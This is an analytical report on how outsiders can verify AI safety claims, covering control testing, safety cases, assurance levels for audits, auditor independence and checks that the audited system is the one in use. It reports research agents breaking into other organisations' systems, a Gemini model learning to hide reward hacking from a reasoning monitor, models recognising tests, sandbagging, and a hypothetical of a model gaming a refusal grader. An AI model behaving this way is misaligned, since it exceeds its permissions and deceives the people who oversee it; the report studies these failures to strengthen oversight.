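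Buscemi and colleagues also sort compliance checks into two types. Controls are checks on process, such as whether documents and safeguards are in place, while testing measures how the system behaves. They class five of their seven robustness checks as testing, but all seven of their human oversight checks as controls. An assessor can confirm that a system has a manual override without finding out whether a tired operator would use it in time.

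### Three statements about one filter

Companies often conflate three claims about a control: that it exists, that it works as designed, and that the outcome it is meant to secure holds. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face during an internal test. According to Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, OpenAI said that it had "intentionally not enabled" its safeguards for the test, and its own report showed that its monitoring failed to flag what the agents were doing. OpenAI could still have truthfully told a customer that it had both safeguards and monitoring, even though the safeguards were switched off and the monitoring missed the problem.

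AS 2201, the American standard for auditing a company's internal financial controls, distinguishes between design effectiveness and operating effectiveness. A control's design is effective if the control would achieve its purpose when competent people operate it as prescribed. Its operation is effective if it works as designed in practice and the people who perform it have the necessary authority and competence. If both are true, the harm that the control was designed to prevent did not happen.

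Now apply this to the filter behind the 99% claim. Suppose that the model on its own refuses 95% of requests for help with cyberattacks, that the filter blocks 88% of the rest, and that the company counts a block as a refusal. The service then fails on

5% × 12% = 0.6%

of requests, so it refuses 99.4%. On paper the design is good enough.

But the 88% may be too high if the engineers measured it on ordinary hacking requests. The filter only matters for requests that have already got past the model, and these will tend to be cleverly disguised. If the filter blocks only 60% of them, the service fails on 5% × 40% = 2% of requests and refuses 98%. The claim would then be false even if the filter worked as designed all year.

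Suppose instead that the design figures are right, but that engineers switched the filter off for three days in October because it was slowing the service down. On those days the service refused only 95%. With equal traffic every day, the rate for the month was

(28 × 99.4% + 3 × 95%) / 31 ≈ 98.97%

which is just too low. A test on any of the other 28 days would have missed this. For this reason auditors who report on the controls of service companies issue two types of report. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date, and a Type 2 report also covers how they operated over a period, often six months or a year. A company that says its filter has "passed an audit" may mean either.

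AS 2201 also ranks the ways to test a control. From weakest to strongest, they are asking people about it, watching it operate, inspecting documents, and performing it again. Asking alone is never enough. A tester can perform the control again by sending requests to the filter or, for a release gate, by giving other reviewers the same evidence and seeing whether they reach the same decision. Minutes showing that a committee approved all twelve of a company's releases would look much the same whether or not its members had studied the evidence. Minutes that record a delayed release and the reason for it are better evidence.

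Harm can also be absent when a control has failed. If nobody asks for help with a cyberattack during the three days without a filter, no harm results, and the company may wrongly credit the filter. A month without harm is therefore weak evidence that a control works.

### Why a sincere self-assessment is weak evidence

When a company assesses its own controls, it chooses the test, the threshold for passing and the results to report. A dishonest company can abuse these choices, but the assessment can also be wrong when the company is honest.

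The engineers who built the filter often write its test too. If they didn't consider that someone might ask in Welsh, they won't have built the filter to handle Welsh requests or included any in the test. Passing the test then shows only that the filter handles the cases they thought of.

People also look harder at disappointing results. Suppose an automatic grader first counts 9,850 refusals in 10,000 requests. The team is surprised, rechecks the 150 apparent failures and finds that 80 were good refusals the grader had misread. The corrected count is 9,930, which passes the rewritten claim's threshold of 9,917. But nobody rechecked the 9,850 apparent refusals, because they looked fine. If the grader was wrong about 1% of them, there are about 98 more failures and the true count is about 9,832. That is low enough to contradict the claim, even though each correction was right and nobody on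 the team was dishonest.

In 2026, Anthropic discovered that its search for incidents involving its models had been incomplete. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company scanned roughly 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The scan had missed a set of records, which Anthropic found in August while assembling material for METR, the outside evaluator. Those records contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no others of similar severity.

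Anthropic appears to have been sincere, since it published both the incidents and the mistake. But a reader of its July announcement would have believed there were three incidents, and the error was discovered because the company was preparing to show its records to somebody else. Even the larger search relied on Claude to review the 9.2 million records that a simpler scan had flagged. Gioino quotes Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI, who called the AI tools that investigators used on the agents' records in the Hugging Face case "super, super unreliable".

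### What developers can see that others cannot

Developers can reasonably argue that nobody else could control their models' risks as well. They have the model without its filter, the training data, the records of every test and the model's written reasoning. If they find a fault, they can quickly retrain the model or close an account. An outsider with an ordinary account sees only the answers, and would struggle to tell whether a refusal came from the model or the filter.

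Much of what the public knows about failures also comes from developers' own reports. These admissions are fairly credible, but they are much weaker evidence that the developers had nothing else to report. Developers are also not always the first to disclose a failure. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems before the public learned that the attackers were OpenAI's models.

There are some faults that only the developer is in a position to find, and Google reported one in October 2026.

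### The Gemini 4 Argon case

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers read this text, usually with the help of another model, to catch *reward hacking*, earning a reward in training by a shortcut instead of doing the task. For example, a programming model might write code that recognises the test cases and prints the expected results. The reasoning often mentions the shortcut openly, so it is a useful warning.

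Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's reasoning itself. A model can avoid such a penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by not writing about them. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's safety report. Over the run, open discussion of shortcuts, which Google measured by the frequency of hacking-related terms, fell by 61%, while signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

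Suppose the model used 100 shortcuts in a batch of tasks at the start, mentioning about 89 of them and taking 11 silently. If the 26% rise applies to the shortcuts themselves, by the end it used 126 in the same number of tasks, about 46 of them silently. A monitor that only counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement.

The text also became less trustworthy when it did not mention a shortcut. Suppose the model initially took shortcuts in 20% of its tasks and never mentioned one it had not taken. A reader who found no mention and concluded that there was no shortcut would have been wrong about 3% of the time at first and about 11% of the time by the end.

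This was a small run and not part of any model that Google released. There is decent evidence that the penalty was the cause, because the mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the process that gave out penalties. The reasoning was still somewhat useful, since the model mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts. But more training might have removed those mentions too, and Google cites this case as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

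Once developers train a system on an indicator, the indicator gradually stops being evidence, because training makes it look better whether or not the behaviour behind it has improved. This could happen to the 99% figure. If the same automatic grader rewards refusals in training and counts them in the final test, the model may have learned to write answers that the grader counts as refusals, perhaps by opening with "I can't help with that" and then giving the instructions anyway. To avoid this, the company has to keep one grader and one set of requests entirely out of training. Outsiders have to rely on the company's own statement that it did so.

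Cheng also points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test for that ability did not exist yet. Anyone who monitored the model by reading its reasoning was relying on an untested assumption.

### Models without safeguards inside the company

A control that works on a developer's public service may be absent from models used inside the company. In October 2026 Gioino reported that companies that build the most powerful models often run them internally with key safeguards switched off. Gioino based the report on remarks by Chan and a GovAI colleague, Sam Manning, at a briefing in Washington on 29 September. Chan said models inside the companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing".

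The two had just published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors also include OpenAI's chief scientist, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton. The paper is mainly about a future risk, that AI systems which do AI research could speed up progress enormously. Chan, Winter and colleagues also criticize current reporting rules for covering companies' internal use of AI for research poorly. The finding does not come from this paper.

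Kwon and Casper's *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) is a better source. It states that internally deployed systems "often operate with reduced safeguards and expanded capabilities", and gives the example of "helpful-only" models, which companies design to comply with any request and use for research. The companies have also confirmed particular cases. Anthropic wrote that its models ran without the usual cyber safeguards in all four of its incidents and called this standard for cybersecurity tests. Only the companies have the records needed to count how often models run with reduced safeguards in other work.

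Developers have a good reason to test models without filters. A filter would hide the abilities that testers are trying to measure, and a company that never tested the unfiltered model could not say whether it had crossed a capability threshold. This reason does not extend to using unfiltered models for everyday work, which matters more as models do more of that work. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures, in which AI did 1% of research and development work in March 2026 with people supervising it only at a high level, and 26% in August.

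On 18 November, OpenAI said it now monitors models across most internal and external uses, including every internal use that involves tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. This describes where the control exists. It doesn't establish whether the new version would have caught the agents in July, when OpenAI already had monitoring.

The law regulates developers' internal use of their models to some extent. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), a guide for developers' safety teams, explains that rules in California, New York and the EU require plans and risk reports for internal use. Its definition of internal use includes staff running a public model with weaker filters. However, Kwon and Casper find that the rules leave it unclear whether internal deployment triggers some of these duties.

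All of this is consistent with the 99% claim, which covers only the public service. But some staff at any leading developer probably have a version without the safeguards.

### Claim, argument, evidence

A safety case is meant to explain why a developer's controls should be enough, which a list of the controls does not do. Industries such as nuclear power and railways have used safety cases for decades, and Britain required them for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988.

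A safety case has three elements. The *claim* is what the author wants to establish, the *evidence* is the test results, records and analyses, and the *argument* explains why the evidence supports the claim. Authors usually split the main claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to support directly. For the claim that the public service refused at least 99% of requests for help with cyberattacks in October, the case might look like this:

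| Smaller claim | Evidence | A reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| Every request passed through the filter. | Routing records for October | Engineers may have switched the filter off when traffic was heavy. |
| The model and filter together refuse at least 99% of requests like those in the test. | 9,930 refusals in a random sample of 10,000 | The company may have used the same grader in training. |
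| The test requests resemble what attackers send. | A comparison with a sample of real traffic | The best-disguised attacks may look like ordinary requests in that sample. |
| Nobody changed the model or the filter during October. | The release log | The log may leave out small changes to the filter's settings. |

The argument is that if all four smaller claims are true, the main claim very probably is too. Writing it out this way lets a critic see which step to attack and shows how doubts add up. If each of the four claims has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false may be as high as 20%, even though each claim looks solid on its own.

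### Looking for reasons to doubt

The usual objection to safety cases is that an engineer whose company asks for a document arguing that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is safe. Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, has argued that this encourages confirmation bias and that safety engineers should instead try to show that the system is unsafe.

The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, although the type had a safety case that was supposed to identify such dangers. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found the safety case was full of errors. The people responsible had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the case as paperwork.

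An AI company is under at least as much temptation, because its safety case is often due shortly before a release, when hundreds of colleagues are waiting for approval.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby try to meet the objection with a method they call Assurance 2.0 (2020). They use the term *defeater* for any reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument. Authors and reviewers should search for defeaters, record each one in the case and resolve it, either by refuting it with further evidence or by accepting it and changing the system or the claim. They must state any doubt that remains and justify tolerating the risk. The aim is a case so thorough that no credible new information would be likely to change the decision. Bloomfield and Rushby also want authors to weigh evidence by how well it distinguishes the claim from its opposite, much as Bayes' rule does.

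Of the doubts in the table, the company could settle the one about the grader by having people who had no part in the training regrade a random sample of answers. If the routing records confirm that there were three days without a filter, the company has to withdraw the claim about October or restrict it to the other 28 days. Hiring skilled attackers can reduce the doubt about disguised attacks but not remove it, so somebody has to decide whether to release the model with that doubt on record.

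This is a good reply, and it addresses more than the authors' psychology, because a recorded doubt is hard to forget when a deadline approaches. Its weakness is that it depends on who searches for the doubts. A team that never thought of Welsh will not record a doubt about it, and a team under pressure can fill the list with easy doubts. Outside reviewers can add doubts that insiders missed, if the company lets them read the case. The company may be reluctant to publish the case, since a list of unresolved doubts about a cyber filter would also help attackers. The public may then learn only that the company has a safety case and considers it adequate.

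## What does an outside audit establish?

An outside auditor can read the safety case that a company won't publish, rerun its tests and interview its engineers. Readers then get a conclusion from someone who has seen the evidence, though they don't see most of it themselves.

### From a claim to an opinion

Suppose the company asks an auditor to check the rewritten claim about October. They first agree on the *scope*, here the public service from 1 to 31 October, excluding any version that only staff or selected customers use. They also agree on the *criteria* for judging the claim, in this case the company's misuse policy and the rule that 9,917 refusals in 10,000 are enough. The company then gives the auditor *access* to systems, records and people.

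Auditors rarely have time to examine everything, so they take samples. Suppose again that engineers switched the filter off for three days in October. An auditor who inspects the filter's records for 10 randomly chosen days leaves 21 days unexamined, and the chance that all three bad days are among those 21 is

(21 × 20 × 19) / (31 × 30 × 29) ≈ 30%

If three of a month's 31 days have problems, an auditor has to inspect 19 days chosen at random to bring the chance of missing all three below 5%. If the company picks the days, the calculation no longer applies, and the auditor could inspect 28 good days without learning anything about the other three. When a program can read the records, the auditor should check all 31 days. But interviews and committee minutes take people's time, so auditors will keep sampling those.

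Finally, the auditor states an *opinion*. In accountancy, a clean opinion accepts the claim, an adverse opinion rejects it, and a qualified opinion accepts it with a stated exception. An auditor who could not get enough evidence disclaims an opinion, which is close to the verdict "undecidable" in Zhao and colleagues' scheme. Auditors disregard errors that are not *material*, that is, not large enough to change a reader's decision. Here, three days without a filter are material if they bring the month's refusal rate below 99%.

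Brundage and colleagues add that if a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against the company, as auditors in other fields already do.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

ISAE 3000, the accountancy standard behind Zhao and colleagues' scheme, allows a practitioner to give two levels of assurance. For *reasonable assurance*, the practitioner does enough work to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, then concludes that the claim is fairly stated in all material respects. This gives high confidence but not certainty. For *limited assurance*, the practitioner does less work, accepts a higher risk, and concludes only that nothing has come to their attention to suggest the claim is materially wrong.

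For the 99% claim, limited assurance might mean interviewing the test team, comparing the advertised figure with the test report and following up anything odd. Reasonable assurance would also require the practitioner to regrade a sample of answers, test the release log and check that the filter was running.

The two conclusions sound alike to most people, and a company could print "independently assured" after either. But someone who has barely looked can truthfully say that nothing came to their attention, so the standard requires even limited assurance to be meaningful. It also requires the practitioner to summarise the work done, which readers need to tell a thorough search from a quick one.

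### The four AI Assurance Levels

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for grading audits of leading AI developers. At each higher level, the auditor sees more and takes less on trust.

In an AAL-1 audit, the auditors examine one system for a few weeks, or at most a few months. They can query several versions of the model, read its written reasoning, switch safety filters on and off, and see limited internal information. They run their own private tests for dangerous abilities, do some *red-teaming*, in which people attack the system to find weaknesses, and interview key staff. A typical conclusion is "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". They will miss abilities that take sophisticated methods to draw out, undisclosed systems, and anything the company deliberately hides, because they largely take the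 company's statements at face value.

At AAL-2 the auditors spend months, look at company practices as well as systems, and rely mainly on evidence they have gathered themselves. They get partial access to the models' internals, samples of the training and testing logs, records of computing power and the unredacted safety case. They repeat some of the company's own tests, look for *sandbagging* (a model doing badly on purpose), and check that the model they examined is the one in use. They might conclude that they reproduced the company's results and that the company applied its release gate to this model. They assume that their samples are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving them, so they could still miss problems outside those samples or a long-running deception.

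AAL-3 is closer to permanent supervision. The lead auditor stays for years, has full access to every model, may examine any decision or process, and watches major decisions as the company makes them. Software monitors the models and computing use throughout. An auditor could then say that no undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size. That conclusion assumes that the monitoring works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent, so somebody who tampered with the monitoring software or the hardware might escape detection.

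Brundage and colleagues borrow from arms control for AAL-4. Several independently chosen teams would make unannounced inspections, take hardware apart to look for tampering, and offer rewards to whistleblowers. Secure hardware and cryptographic logs would record what ran where. The audit's conclusion should hold even if a rich and determined company tried to cheat. The remaining risks are a wholly new way to evade the checks or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography.

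The costs and dates below are the authors' estimates from January 2026, and they called the cost estimates loose and very uncertain. The statements in the last column are invented.

| Level | Estimated cost | Estimated readiness | What an auditor could say about the 99% claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | $300,000–600,000 | Already possible | "The version we were given refused 9,930 of our 10,000 requests. The company tells us that customers get the same version." |
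| AAL-2 | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 | "We also reran the company's test with a similar result. Customers had this version, and the filter was on, on the days we sampled." |
| AAL-3 | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 | "We monitored the service throughout October. We also know of every version without the filter that appears in the company's systems." |
| AAL-4 | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 | "All of this would hold even if the company had tried to deceive us, including by running a hidden version without the filter." |

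In their dates for the top two levels, Brundage and colleagues assumed that significant investment would begin soon. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all leading developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

A higher level of audit mostly reduces how much a reader has to trust the company. It does much less to show whether the result holds for requests outside the test, which is the third part of the 99% claim. Brundage and colleagues ask auditors to check that tests resemble real use, but this takes skill in designing tests, which hardware inspection cannot replace.

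### Abstraction error

An auditor can be right about everything in scope and still leave readers with a false belief about the company. This happens when someone treats a part, or a simplified picture, as enough to judge the whole. Brundage and colleagues call this an *abstraction error* and describe four ways to make one.

*Portfolio blindness* means auditing only the best-behaved or most visible system. Developers run many versions at once, including research models, previews for partners and special editions for single customers. A clean opinion on the public service is true, but misleading if people read it as covering every version.

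*Configuration drift* can occur even if nobody changes the model. If engineers relax a filter, connect a new tool or send some users' requests to a cheaper model, the system is no longer the one that was audited.

A third mistake is to assume that safe parts make a safe whole. Suppose the model fails on 1% of requests, and an attacker's program sends 50 differently worded versions of the same request. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one version gets through is

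1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

The company's claim about requests is still true. But a bank that reads "99%" as the chance of stopping an attacker is badly mistaken, unless the company also notices and blocks people who keep trying.

A company can protect its public service well but its stored model weights badly. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any filter, so the official service's refusal rate doesn't protect anyone from that thief. According to Brundage and colleagues, at least two leading AI companies have had research-related intellectual property stolen.

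They conclude that auditors should treat the whole company as the main unit of analysis. That would help a regulator or an insurer, but it may be more than a customer with one narrow question needs. A narrow audit does no harm as long as its report states the limits where people will read them, though the company's advertisement probably won't mention them.

### Why a conclusion expires

An audit applies to a particular combination of model, filter and instructions. Suppose engineers make 60 changes to these in the month after the audit, and each has a 1% chance of pushing the refusal rate below 99%. If the chances are independent, the probability that none of the changes does so is 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 55%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a series of small, individually reasonable changes can make an audit out of date.

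Repeating the full audit after each change would be far too expensive. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check each thing about as often as it changes. Auditors could review a company's safety culture and decision-making once or twice a year, examine a release or a serious incident when it happens, and leave the filter's settings to automatic monitoring. A certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and would lapse or be reviewed if one of them changed materially. Certificates in aviation and information security already work somewhat like this.

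It is hard to decide which changes are material. Accountants can measure materiality in money, but a one-line change to a model's instructions may do nothing or may undo a safeguard. There was no agreed threshold in January. An auditor could set a rough one for the 99% claim by sending a few hundred new requests after every change and running a full test if failures rose.

### What evaluators did in 2026

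Brundage and colleagues found in December 2025 that most evaluators could only query a model as any user would, worked under confidential contracts, and had few common standards. The researchers counted METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first AAL-1 audits.

METR's later work at Anthropic went deeper. In September, METR (2026) described an evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 that relied mostly on material from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also ran a few of its own tests during ten business days of access. Anthropic could edit METR's summary, but METR approved the final wording. This evaluation is at about the lower edge of AAL-1.

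In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of a report using only Anthropic's internal version. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part. It did neither, and the three METR reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Readers need to be told this because they never see the reviews that a company vetoes.

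Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff had meanwhile spent eleven weeks working inside Anthropic between August and October, with a combined effort of about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. In length and access this looks like AAL-2, a few months later than the January estimate. But it covered only how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, so it was much narrower than an AAL-2 review of a company.

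METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. One benchmark index gave 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, while other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Even with months of access, METR produced an estimate with a wide range, not a verified number.

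The access did reveal a difference between the company's public and private reports. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic reported publicly in August that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

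An auditor who checked only whether 1.97 is less than 2 would have approved the public sentence. METR caught the problem because it could read both versions and asked how readers would understand the sentence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders with only the published report would have struggled to reach that view.

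### The access that developers have promised

The pressure for deeper access came partly from accidents. Holz notes in *Who checks what AI can do?* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed in 2026 that research models had escaped their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Holz credits the companies for disclosing this but points out that outsiders had no way to discover or reproduce what had happened. That is slightly too strong for the Hugging Face case, because Hugging Face noticed the break-in itself, though it could not see what the agents had been doing inside OpenAI.

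Part of the problem was that evaluators usually received the finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Such tests also reveal little about a company's monitoring or its response to alarming behaviour. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, wants evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. It has been taking steps to become such an evaluator, so it has an interest in the answer, but its argument about timing seems right.

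On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to slow down and proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies to confirm that they had. On 15 October, Anthropic announced employee-like access for a METR team in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It also named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and noted that it had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR team has six people, with company equipment and desks. Huo's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that OpenAI is also expanding its work with outside evaluators.

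There is still little agreement on what an AI auditor has to do. The AI Evaluator Forum has published a first standard, AEF-1, which covers areas including conflicts of interest, payment and evaluators' freedom to choose their methods. But in January there were no accepted criteria for how much evidence is enough. In September, Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard defined a rigorous audit. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the American board that inspects accounting firms. The new body would set standards with government approval and could strip bad auditors of their accreditation.

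### Do audits produce knowledge or comfort?

In *The Audit Society* (1997), accounting professor Michael Power argued that audits had spread through British public life partly because they reassure people. Good teaching and good medical care are hard to observe, so auditors examine an institution's own system for controlling quality, and the institution learns to keep the records that auditors like. If a scandal happens despite the audits, people usually ask for more auditing.

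An auditor of the 99% claim could likewise find every policy and signed test record in order without sending the filter a single request. Preparing these documents may also leave staff less time to improve the filter.

Brundage and colleagues warn against audits that turn into a "checkbox exercise". They propose that auditors choose their own tests, attack the system and reproduce the company's results. This answers Power's objection where auditors can measure the outcome directly, as they can with refusals. It answers the objection less well for safety culture or the quality of a committee's judgement, where auditors have to rely on interviews and paperwork.

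A reader can also check whether an auditor ever reaches conclusions that the client dislikes. METR's November reviews did fairly well by that measure, since they disputed both a sentence in Anthropic's report and how far the company was from its own warning threshold. But two reviews of one company are limited evidence, and a careful company will sometimes deserve a clean opinion.

### Who pays, and who opens the door

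A company that chooses and pays its auditor can switch to a more lenient one the next year. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired their own pollution auditors. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it does not show how much of the improvement was due to the change in payment alone.

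*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it, although the company says pooled or government funding would be better. METR took no payment for its eleven weeks of work. Donations fund METR, which discloses that AI companies also give it access and tokens. It therefore already meets a condition that Brundage and colleagues set only for AAL-3, that the auditor's pay must come from somewhere other than the company.

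Unpaid evaluators still depend on the company for access. They know that the company may not let them back after a harsh report, and Brundage and colleagues name continued access, alongside future work, as a possible source of bias. Friendship may also bias auditors. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors with a badge and a desk go to staff drinks and find it harder to criticise people they like. The law professor Lilian Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". But Chiodo also says that auditors need access to people more than to documents, and it is hard to give them that access without risking capture. It might help to rotate the auditors, or to have colleagues who never visit the company write the final report.

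The company's control over publication may be a problem for an outside audit. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions and to reveal whether they depended on redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Amodei has promised that Anthropic will not redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

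These terms are much better than a veto. They let the public rely on METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's, which is a gain because METR has less to lose from bad news. However, METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert might have read it differently, and outsiders have no way to check. Brundage and colleagues propose sending the full report to the company's board, and in some cases to a regulator, so that at least one other body could check the auditor's reasoning.

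Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. On the evidence so far, it has produced meaningful information, but oversight usually also requires that someone can act on that information against the company's wishes. An evaluator who can only publish depends on customers, investors or governments to do so.

### Access is not yet evidence

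Access alone does not verify a claim about an AI system. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this point in its title and asks how to ensure that the promised access produces useful results. Chiodo thinks an auditor given a million documents can do no more than one given none. Chiodo also thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because only someone with the same expertise can judge that person's work. Few organisations could assemble such a team. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

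An auditor can turn access into evidence by first deciding what to look for and what would count as a failure. Given the filter's records, an auditor might write down in advance that any gap longer than a minute contradicts the claim that every request passed through the filter. Brundage and colleagues recommend registering such plans before the results are known, as scientists do. The plan should leave the auditor free to investigate unexpected findings, because an auditor who follows it too strictly may miss a more serious problem.

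Other auditors have too little access. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper and colleagues argued that an audit cannot be rigorous if the auditor can only query the model. With access to a model's internals, auditors can calculate stronger attacks, study how the model arrives at an answer, and retrain it slightly to bring out abilities that do not normally show up. They also need documents about how the company built and tested it. At that time, most evaluators had none of this. Two years later, METR can see models' reasoning and a good deal of internal data, but companies still grant such access at their own discretion, and few evaluators receive it.

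The argument is strongest for claims about what a model *cannot* do, since a model may refuse a task it is able to do. Ordinary accounts may be the best access for checking the narrower claim that the public service refused certain requests in October, since they give auditors the same service customers get.

Another advantage of outside audits is that the company and the model are less likely to recognise a test. In May, Apollo Research (2026) cited models' ability to recognise tests as a reason to give evaluators access to models' internals. In August, the research lab Transluce gave leading models the same tasks while varying who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the person appeared to work at an AI lab. Older models sometimes revealed in their reasoning that they had recognised the person. Newer ones no longer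 do, according to Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce.

If auditors identify themselves as auditors, the 99% they measure may be a little too high. Chiodo wants to sample the model when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt replies that sampling everyday use doesn't help anyone anticipate new problems. Both seem right, and an audit of the 99% claim could use ordinary accounts to measure the rate and internal access to look for ways the claim might fail. Google DeepMind has piloted one possible remedy for companies training on the test questions. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes this remedy, which relies on cryptographically secure environments.

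### "We confirmed" and "we found nothing"

An auditor who finds no problem has learned something only if the search would probably have found one. Let *p* be the reader's belief beforehand that there is no problem, and *d* the chance that the audit detects a problem if there is one. If the auditor raises no false alarms, then by Bayes' rule the belief after a clean report should be

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*))

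Suppose a reader thinks the filter is equally likely to have run all October or to have been off for three days. If an auditor checks 10 random days and finds the filter on each time, the reader's belief that it ran all month rises from 50% to about 77%. After 19 such days it is about 95%. If the auditor finds the filter on for all 31 days and the records are genuine, the auditor can write that it was on throughout October, rather than only that the audit found no gap.

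This works because the auditor has a complete list of days and knows what a gap looks like. For many claims about AI, nobody can calculate *d*. In June, METR (2026) evaluated the model Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model in METR's earlier evaluations had solved. METR reported that it could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities with these tasks and would need harder ones. It still judged, partly from other evidence, that the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. This judgment is an informed opinion, which METR openly labelled as such, rather than a measurement.

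Auditors can verify a claim when they have set the test beforehand, gathered the decisive evidence themselves and covered the claim's whole scope, and when the reader accepts whatever they still took on trust. A competent laboratory could test the claim that the public service refused at least 99% of a defined pool of requests in October, and the AAL-2 check on which version was running would complete the verification. Today's auditors cannot verify that nobody has a copy without the safeguards; they can report only that they looked in certain places and found none.

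## How can anyone tell that the system checked is the system in use?

Suppose a laboratory tests the company's system and counts 9,940 refusals in 10,000 requests. A week later, a new customer signs up for a service with the same name. The result applies to this customer only if the service still runs the system the laboratory tested. Auditors call a checkable link between the tested system and the one in use a *chain of custody*. The term comes from criminal trials, where the police have to account for everyone who handled a piece of evidence.

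### What can change behind one name

Engineers can retrain a model's weights or *quantise* them, which means storing them less precisely so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. They can also leave the weights alone and change a filter, the documents that the system looks up before it answers, or the *system prompt* (the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation). These changes cause configuration drift. Large services also have a *router*, a program that sends each request to one of several models.

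Any of these can make the 99% claim false even if nobody has changed the model in the test report. If the router sends a tenth of all requests to a smaller model that refuses only 95%, a refusal rate of 99.4% falls to just under 99%. That is about the same drop as after three days without a filter in October.

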